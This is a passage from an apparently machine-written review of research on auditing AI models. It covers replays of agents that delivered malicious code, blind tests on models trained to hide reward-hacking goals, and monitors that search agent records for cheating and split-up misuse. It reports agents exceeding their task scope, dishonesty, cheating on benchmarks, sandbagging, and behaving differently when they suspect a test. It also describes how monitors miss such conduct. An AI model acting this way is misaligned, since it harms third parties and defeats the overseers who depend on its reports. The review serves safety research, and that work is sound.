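| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
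|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5's rate shows that its attack in July was not a fluke. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack already under way but almost never carried one out in the new scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the stricter measure, which doesn't count preparations. The rest suggests that a replay from late in an episode mostly tests whether an agent will stop, and is much weaker evidence of whether it would have started.

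The last two rows show that the same rate can have different causes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited obstacles, so it might well attack if the attack were easier.

### Anthropic's replays of a similar attack

For one incident in its September assessment, Anthropic replayed an earlier attack by Mythos 5. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic had explained the incident by saying that the model believed its targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic later decided that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's own statements.

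The researchers restarted the episode just before the model committed to the upload and planted signs that the internet was either real or fake. With signs that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, whichever signs it saw.

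A single line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. After reading this line, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. AISI's 16 clarifications were also explicit but had no such effect. This may be because AISI restarted its episode after the attack had begun. Placement may also matter, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary.

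Another of Anthropic's experiments supports both reasons. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started.

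Replays can also distinguish agents that behave alike. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Opus 4.7 seems to have been careless about whether it had permission, whereas Mythos 5 went ahead despite strong signs that it could do real harm.

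### Where the two accounts of the AISI incident differ

AISI studied the worst transcript in depth and then built new scenarios, while Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task. The two accounts agree on much of what happened, and both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

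XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement about why newer models behaved better. They might have been trained better, or they might have been more aware of being evaluated.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. In September, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. But AISI found that the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that its scenarios were tests of alignment, so it declines to attribute their lower attack rates to better alignment. That caution seems right for AISI's scenarios, because a drop in biased reasoning on a different evaluation doesn't show how the newer models would act there if they didn't suspect a test.

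### When the agent recognises a test

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If a later version has the same dispositions but suspects a test in 98% of runs instead of 2%, its attack rate will fall from about 59% to 1%. More runs would measure both rates more precisely, but they wouldn't show that only the model's level of suspicion had changed.

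Suspicion can also raise the attack rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. A model that thinks someone is checking its behaviour may instead behave better. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the rules of its task. AISI left this model out of its main replay results for the same reason.

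A model's silence is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test, so an investigator who compares only the runs without expressed suspicion may still include runs in which the model was suspicious. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true rate of suspicion during the task could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

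A more realistic simulation would help, but it can't show what a model does when it has good reason to think a scene is fake. In Anthropic's simulated version of the earlier attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

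Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said in July that it was in a simulation, and it was wrong. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

### The investigator's choices

A replay measures how often an agent takes a given action in one constructed scene, and that rate can change a lot when the scene is built differently. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulation but delivered an attack in at most 1% of AISI's new scenarios. The scenes and the definitions of harm differed, so neither figure measures the models' general tendency to attack. Comparing two versions of the same scene is more reliable because whatever is artificial about the scene affects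 both.

Even a clear difference between runs can only favour some of the explanations the investigator has thought of over others. When Mythos 5 stops after a reminder, it might care about the rules or follow the most recent text it has read. Moving the reminder back three turns helped to separate these explanations, but only because someone had thought of the second one. An investigator who tries many edits also has to allow for some differences arising by chance, as a monitor does when testing many groups of deployments.

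The wording of a question matters too. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in its main comparison often contradicted their answers by continuing the attack. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three.

The replay must also use the same model weights and hidden instructions. An outside investigator may not know whether the developer has changed them.

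Finally, researchers need to find an episode worth replaying. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the rules. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a later search for similar cases covered roughly 481 million.

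## Blind tests on models trained to hide a goal

Nobody knows for certain why Mythos 5 kept attacking, so nobody can check the investigators' explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a goal into a model themselves, then asking people or other AI models to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often a method gets it right.

Without a known answer, it is hard to tell a good audit from a bad one. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had language models invent scenarios to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. With one pairing of auditor and agent, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the agent's behaviour on a similar test. With one pairing, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could base its scenarios on a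 real codebase. The agents had not changed. Nobody had planted the cheating, so there was no correct score to compare these with.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

For an early blind test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of the supposed errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and lower scores to Kotlin code that allows empty values.

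The model learned partly from documents about the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the kind of story found in such documents. In it, an invented Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry give high scores to things that users dislike. A follow-up finds that they also give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, which gives a model that wants high scores a reason to hide that it wants them.

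Each of these biases looks like a separate habit. A thousand recipes with chocolate would show only that the model tends to add chocolate. To find the objective, an auditor has to connect the recipes with the Kotlin code and work out that reward models supposedly give both high scores.

Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes how teams identified it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with such tools did much better than the team without access to the training data, which was presumably the one that failed. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools and how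 much from the data. A single team's failure is also weak evidence about what behaviour alone can reveal.

Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A model that has learned to hide its goal when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. An auditor can use this technique without access to the model's internals, but not through an ordinary chat window.

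### AuditBench

Teams of people can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models and had an AI agent investigate each many times.

The AuditBench models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or slipping self-promotion into summaries. Some of the behaviours are habits rather than goals, such as becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on. AuditBench therefore mostly tests whether an investigator can describe a hidden behaviour, which is easier than working out whether a goal lies behind it.

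The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found it in PRISM-4. Many of the models then confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the answers to remove them. They trained some models only on the rewritten answers and others with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models confessed least. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

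The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which could write its own prompts and hold long conversations with the target. After producing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator had | Runs with a correct guess |
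|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one unusual way of prompting, used one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages written as the user, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuations of plain text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

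The gain came from the batches, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the investigator read all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it often didn't, and it never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number of prompts and how much from their variety.

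Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier, since an investigator can include flattery and self-promotion on any list. An investigator allowed only one guess would do worse.

Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, and in 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations and then with KTO. With batches of plain-text continuations, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but this tool helped much less with the others. A model trained on thousands of documents about its hidden goal may well write another when asked to continue a text. In those cases, the investigator is recovering the training data as much as inferring anything from behaviour.

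### One answer, many answers and chosen prompts

An observer who sees one answer at a time has the hardest job. Srivastav and colleagues put language models in this position, as judges of responses to 4,000 questions. They used prompts instead of training to induce ten kinds of manipulation, such as false claims of consensus, in half of the responses.

When the judges didn't know what kind of manipulation to look for, they made opposite mistakes. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of manipulative responses but flagged only 3% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of manipulative responses but flagged 66% of harmless ones. If one response in 100 were manipulative, about 14% of o3's flags and 1.5% of Opus 4's would be correct. The problem persisted in newer models. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative responses (27%).

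Giving o3 definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation cut its miss rate from 52% to 33%, and naming the right kind cut it to 22%. These conditions were favourable because the manipulation was overt and fitted in a single response.

A single suspicious answer is also weak evidence because ordinary models produce such answers too. Srivastav and colleagues gave three publicly available models five prompts for each kind of manipulation. For each kind, every model gave at least one manipulative response, although nobody had planted a hidden goal in any of them. The results varied from run to run.

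A few answers to well-chosen questions can reveal more. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) questioned 14 of the AuditBench models about themselves, with instructions that pressed them to disclose any hidden goal. A blind auditor read three randomly drawn answers from a model and described what it thought the model was hiding. It named at least the right topic in 38% of draws. The figure was 78% for copies of these models trained on their answers to everyday requests. The copies seem to have learned the secret more readily than they learned to deny it. The gap narrowed when the auditor read more answers, so extra answers presumably helped most with the original models.

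Repeating a direct question works badly on a model that has learned to deny having a hidden goal. The KTO-trained models confessed in 0.3% of answers on average. At that rate, it takes about 1,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one confession. But ordinary Llama, which was not trained to hide a goal, also makes up goals under this kind of pressure. In 9% of its answers, it described something like a wish for users to become emotionally attached to it. A thousand questions would produce about 90 false confessions to that goal alone, and an auditor could easily miss or dismiss a true one.

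Passive samples are useful for some goals and almost useless for others. Prasanna and colleagues also measured how often each planted behaviour showed in answers to everyday requests. Flattery appeared in over 80% of the answers, so an observer would see it almost immediately. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Its behaviour appeared in about 0.01% of answers, so an observer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even then, a single kind review of a researcher's work would look like politeness.

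The AuditBench investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting. It did much better when it had the model write batches of messages in the user's role, because the model repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested that the user's employer mattered, so the investigator changed that detail, asking for feedback as a researcher from Anthropic and as one from another laboratory. The model responded differently. With the batch tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

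Records that an auditor didn't collect can also be distracting. The 50 summaries in AuditBench came from an automated tester called Petri, which had run about 318 conversations with each model. Investigators given the summaries found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those who could only chat. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. They questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

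Having the right hypothesis can matter more than having records of the agent's behavior. When Slater and colleagues gave their auditors only a short description of the related cheating test, without records of the agent taking it, the auditors got most of the same rise in scores. In AuditBench, the investigators sometimes had the evidence and still missed the answer. Summaries of one model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigators attributed it to sycophancy.

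### Recovering the reward used in training

IRL is a more systematic way to learn what training has taught a model. Many language models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model scores their answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If researchers choose the reward model, they can check whether IRL recovers it.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after RLHF. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward. In theory, training changes the model's probabilities to

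π_after(y | x) = π_before(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) ÷ Z(x)

where λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π_after(y | x)/π_before(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

If training makes one answer four times as likely and leaves another's probability unchanged, the first answer's reward is 1.39λ higher than the second's. The last term depends only on the prompt, so the observer can compare two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. Each answer counts as a single action with nothing after it, so the more troublesome ambiguities of longer tasks don't arise.

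Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid it by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the earlier version. They use the network's scores as the reward, and Z(x) cancels because all the answers share a prompt. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher.

This method has a better baseline than most, because the earlier version of a model shares nearly all of its habits. But it can reveal only what changed between the two versions. If a model favoured a supplier just as strongly before RLHF, the two probabilities would be the same and the preference would cancel out. Beigi and colleagues also need some known examples of the bad behaviour to find out which parts of a recovered reward are harmful.

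Earlier experiments show that several different reward functions can fit the same data. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered reward functions from two small models that RLHF had made less toxic. The best one for the larger model correctly classified 88.5% of test sentences as toxic or harmless. Of the 60 they recovered for the smaller model, eight performed about equally well but differed in how much they rewarded harmless text and punished toxic text.

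Such differences can matter once someone uses the reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a distribution of possible rewards and updated it over five rounds of data. A new model trained on the first round's estimate learned to avoid toxic words by producing evasive nonsense. The estimates from later rounds worked about as well as the true reward. More data clearly helped, but each round also added new prompts.

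The distribution narrowed with every round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. That inference holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of the text features they chose. If those features didn't capture a secret preference, the estimate could become very precise without including it.

IRL recovered the reward well in these experiments, but none of them involved a model trained to hide its reward, and the researchers knew to look for toxicity or particular kinds of cheating. An auditor would need IRL least under these conditions.

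### What a clean audit can show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that no behavioural test can verify that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and concluded that many rely on evidence of this kind, although outside inspectors mostly see only a model's outputs. They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or bias.

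Their central point is correct, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem is a formal version of it, but the point applies to proving that a goal is absent. Behavioural audits did find many of the planted goals, even in models that researchers had trained to deny them.

A failed search is also some evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If an audit finds hidden goals 58% of the time, as the best AuditBench tool did, and never reports one in an honest model, then finding nothing cuts the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of about 2.4. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group, the factor is only about 1.3. Both figures are optimistic, because the AuditBench investigator had to make ten guesses about every model and so could never conclude that a model had no hidden goal.

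Repeating the same audit helps less than these factors suggest, because a method that misses a model's goal once will probably miss it again. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with batches of plain-text continuations.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. They propose probes on its activations, experiments that alter its internal components, and comparisons of the model before and after training. They say they would change their minds if such evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at exposing sophisticated misalignment.

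AuditBench gives some support to the sceptics. Sparse autoencoders and the other internal tools never beat the best behavioural ones. On the KTO-trained models, investigators with internal tools did slightly worse on average than those who could only chat. This was partly the investigator's fault. In one case, the internal features pointed to competitive programming, where the model was cheating, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. AuditBench doesn't refute Seth and Sankarapu, because it tested a different set of internal tools from the one they propose.

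Researchers worry most about models that evade audits strategically, but this case remains largely untested. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model does this reliably. The AuditBench models deny their secrets because they were trained to, and they can do so without recognising an audit. The closest thing to a harder test is a game that Taylor and colleagues ran with models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could see only the models' behaviour failed to identify the underperforming ones.

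### How planted goals differ from ordinary ones

A goal that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities a model gives to words before and after such training, and for the model with the reward-model objective, "chocolate" and "Kotlin" were among the words that stood out. Ordinary training changes many things at once and does not include 40,000 documents written to describe the resulting goal.

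How researchers plant a goal can determine which methods for finding it appear to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares several ways of training a model to show the same behaviour and finds no simple rule for predicting which one makes the behaviour easiest to read. The ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the model and the tool used to read it. A tool that does well on one set of planted goals may therefore do badly on another, and it is even less certain to work on goals that arise naturally.

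Planting a goal can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the KTO data caused models to continue past their answer and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from KTO-trained models. An auditor could have recognised those models without learning anything about their goals. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should show the planted behaviour while keeping its general abilities and natural way of writing. According to that paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the behaviour appeared.

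In other ways planted goals may be harder to find. Nobody deliberately trains an ordinary model to deny a particular goal, so it might admit to one when asked. Llama also has habits that nobody planted, and an investigator who found a real problem among them would get no credit for it.

Researchers also have to choose behaviours that show up reliably in the right setting, because otherwise they could not confirm that training had planted the goal. This requirement excludes the goals that are hardest to detect, such as favouring a supplier only on contracts larger than any in the test.

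## Searches through large collections of agent records

In real use, agents meet situations that no tester thought of, so their ordinary records may contain evidence of a goal that did not show up in any audit. But nobody can read all of those records, and the relevant ones may look harmless when read one at a time.

### Evidence that no single record contains

Someone who wants help with a task that a language model would refuse can split it into several innocent-looking requests, send each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time won't find anything to flag.

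In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) look for sets of records that together show a violation of a stated rule, which they call *witness sets*. A witness set may be a single transcript in which an agent plainly cheats, or several records that prove nothing separately. A collection violates the rule if it contains at least one witness set.

Once someone has found a witness set, others can check it by reading a few records. Failing to find one shows much less, because the search may have missed it and the records cover only some of what the agent could do.

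Nobody can check every possible set. A collection of 600 records contains about 63 trillion different sets of six.

### How Meerkat searches

Stein and colleagues built a program called Meerkat to narrow the search. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, with similar lists for records with similar content.
2. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to sort the records into groups, and the groups into larger groups.
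3. A language-model agent receives the rule in plain English, the records and the grouping. It surveys the groups, sets aside those that look ordinary and reads the suspicious ones closely, looking for records that violate the rule together.
4. The agent scores each record for how likely it is to belong to at least one witness set, and gives the whole collection a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

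The same program can look for misuse, cheating or sabotage, because only the rule changes. Someone still has to think of the rule.

### Finding a task split into six parts

Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on 50 cases of biological misuse and 50 of cyber misuse. In each case, six records came from one harmful task that a language model had split into harmless-looking requests. The researchers hid these six among about 20 or 100 times as many harmless records.

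The measure of success was *average precision*, which is calculated from a list of the records sorted from most to least suspicious. At each of the six relevant records, the share of records up to and including that one that are relevant is recorded, and the score is the average of the six shares. A list with all six relevant records at the top scores 1. A list with a relevant record in every seventh place scores 1/7, or 0.143. In a collection of 600, a random order scores about 0.02.

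The table compares Meerkat with a plain agent that searches the same records without the groups, and with a monitor that reads one record at a time. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Harmless records | Language model | Meerkat | Plain agent | One record at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 |
| Biology, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | – |
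| Biology, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| Biology, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | – |
| Cyber, 20 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 |
| Cyber, 20 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 |
| Cyber, 100 times | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
| Cyber, 100 times | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | – |

With 100 times as many harmless records, the monitor that read one record at a time did no better than chance. Meerkat's score of 0.142 on biology is a real improvement, but it is still far from reliable detection.

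The plain agent scored 0.138 on the same test, so most of the improvement came from reading the records together. Grouping the records helped in some tests and did a lot of harm in others. The harm may occur because the six records sometimes land in different groups, and an agent that sets aside ordinary-looking groups then discards some of those records. Stein and colleagues designed an attack on their own program, Meerkat, that added text to the six records to scatter them among unrelated groups. Meerkat's score over ten cyber cases fell from 0.10 to 0.01, which supports this explanation.

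More reasoning seemed to help Meerkat on one cyber case with 100 times as many harmless records. The researchers ran it with GPT-5.4 ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It succeeded in one run at the lowest level and five at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. Success meant only that Meerkat ranked the six records better than chance, and a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in seven even if effort made no difference.

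A witness set of this kind shows that someone could combine the answers into something harmful, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned to. Among the trillions of possible sets in real traffic, some will fit together by coincidence. Coincidence is much less likely if all six requests came from one account, but a search that protects users' privacy may not include that information.

### When one record is enough

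Pooling records helps much less when each contains its own evidence. Stein and colleagues also looked for agents that had cheated on programming tasks. With Qwen3.5 and collections of 100 records, Meerkat scored 0.887 on one set of examples and 0.481 on another. The monitor that read one record at a time scored 0.793 and 0.521.

The test most similar to finding a hidden goal used 403 transcripts of agents doing ordinary computer tasks, such as booking flights. Some agents also had secret instructions to do something harmful, and the researchers removed those instructions from the transcripts. Meerkat scored 0.86 and the simpler monitor scored 0.84. The harmful task could be visible in the transcript of the run where it happened, so other runs added little.

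Meerkat was more useful on unlabelled public records. One collection came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work from the command line. The researchers searched 364 successful runs by the top-ranked entry, which had a pass rate of 81.8%, and confirmed cheating in nine runs on two tasks. On one task, an instruction file added by the entry's software contained the correct answer. On the other, the agent wrote down an answer that it said came from its guidelines.

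Stein and colleagues call this cheating by the developers. The file they quote describes an earlier failed run and the answer that run should have given, so an automatic process may have written it without anyone intending to cheat. The researchers replaced the result of every run that mentioned such files with the result from another entry using the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. This drop probably overstates the effect of the cheating, because many of the files seem to have contained ordinary advice.

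The researchers also searched 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of security puzzles. Meerkat flagged 36 in which the agent seemed to have looked up a published solution. On closer reading, the agent had cheated successfully in 16 (3.4% of the 464 runs), had tried to cheat and failed before solving the puzzle properly in 11, and had behaved legitimately in nine. Four language models had cheated. An earlier study by a US government centre had found four cases, but in a smaller set of controlled tests, so the counts don't show that cheating is four times as common as previously thought.

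The results depended on which language model did the searching. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini found neither of the two tasks with cheating, GPT-5.4 found one and Claude Opus 4.6 found both.

### Comparing groups of runs

Searching for violations of a stated rule can miss misconduct that nobody has thought to describe. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a coding test, in which an agent read through a project's history that contained the solution to its task. Claude Opus 4.6 called this action routine when first shown it, and identified the problem only after it received a report that explained the trick.

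The program Hodoscope suggests where to look and leaves the judgement to a person. It splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific details. The program then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

The map becomes useful when the records come from at least two groups, such as two models on the same tasks or one model on two kinds of task. For each group, Hodoscope estimates the density f(x) of its actions around each point x, then calculates

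difference(x) = f(x) for this group − average f(x) for the other groups

A reviewer looks first at the actions with the largest difference between groups, because these are typical of one group and unusual in the rest.

In one test, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's runs on ordinary coding tasks with its runs on altered versions that it could pass only by cheating. About 1.1% of its actions on the altered tasks were clear cheating. Reviewers who read the actions in the order given by the program Hodoscope would reach the first clear case at about the 4th action, compared with the 91st if they read at random. If Hodoscope ordered the actions without the comparison group, they would reach it at about the 62nd. In two other tests, the comparison made almost no difference, and reviewers would reach cheating within about four actions either way.

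One of those two tests revealed a previously unreported flaw in the Commit0 benchmark. Agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project, but the old code was still in the project's history. Hodoscope's map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 looked there unusually often. After the maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores all appear to be multiples of one sixteenth, so a 12.5-point loss is probably two tasks, and some of it could be luck.

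Which behaviour stands out depends on how the records are grouped. If an assistant favours one supplier for every customer, comparing customers would not reveal it, but comparing the assistant with another company's model might. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct common to all groups is harder to find this way, and that something an agent does in only one run may not form a visible cluster. An assistant that favours its supplier only on very large contracts would probably go undetected because too few runs would show the behaviour.

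A difference between two models also doesn't prove wrongdoing, since they may just have different working habits. A reviewer who finds real misconduct can add examples of it to an ordinary monitor's instructions, but this doesn't always help. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, six examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered the share that GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%. The stronger model may have focused on the examples and stopped checking for anything else.

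### Monitoring systems in use

Developers of AI models have far larger collections than these. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations with its Claude models. AI assistants group and summarise the conversations, so staff can study the patterns without reading anyone's messages. At the time, Anthropic named scale and privacy as the main obstacles to understanding how people used its models.

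Clio mostly shows what people want from Claude, but Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that Clio could also detect new malicious users.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large case of misuse, a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its models. According to Stein and colleagues, the campaign got past the company's safety filters, and Anthropic discovered it only through careful monitoring after the fact.

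In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, use a newer program of the same kind, Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules, but had no other say in them. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, which gave it a natural comparison group.

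IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises OpenAI's March account of how the coding agents its staff use behave. These agents can reach some of the company's internal systems. After each session, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and more than 99.9% of the traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

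If the monitor read at least ten million independent runs, then with 95% confidence fewer than three runs in ten million would set off the highest alert. That limit doesn't account for scheming that the monitor fails to recognise, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure confidently how much the monitor misses. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but those were only the cases that employees had noticed.

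### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Changes in real alarm rates are hard to interpret because users and tasks change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling the last turn of 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal coding agents with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The monitor graded each new turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above and Sol received 73. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the true reduction from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%.

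But fewer flags don't necessarily mean less misconduct. The monitor graded the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor was only about half as likely to catch Astra's misconduct as Sol's, it would have produced these counts even with no improvement in behaviour. Astra also broke fewer restrictions in other OpenAI tests that measured what the models did, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

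In 9.6% of the simulated runs, Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at grade 3 than Sol. This reduces but doesn't remove the concern that Astra had fewer flags because it suspected a test.

Grade 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received it. OpenAI says this grade has appeared only in false alarms or in artificial cases meant to test the monitor.

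### A user's aim, a flaw in training or a model's own goal

A suspicious pattern in pooled records can reflect what a user or the writer of the agent's instructions wants, a habit that training produced by accident, or a goal that the model itself pursues. The table shows how these three would typically differ.

| Source of the pattern | Where it appears | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's aim | In one customer's records, or under one set of instructions | A different customer or different instructions |
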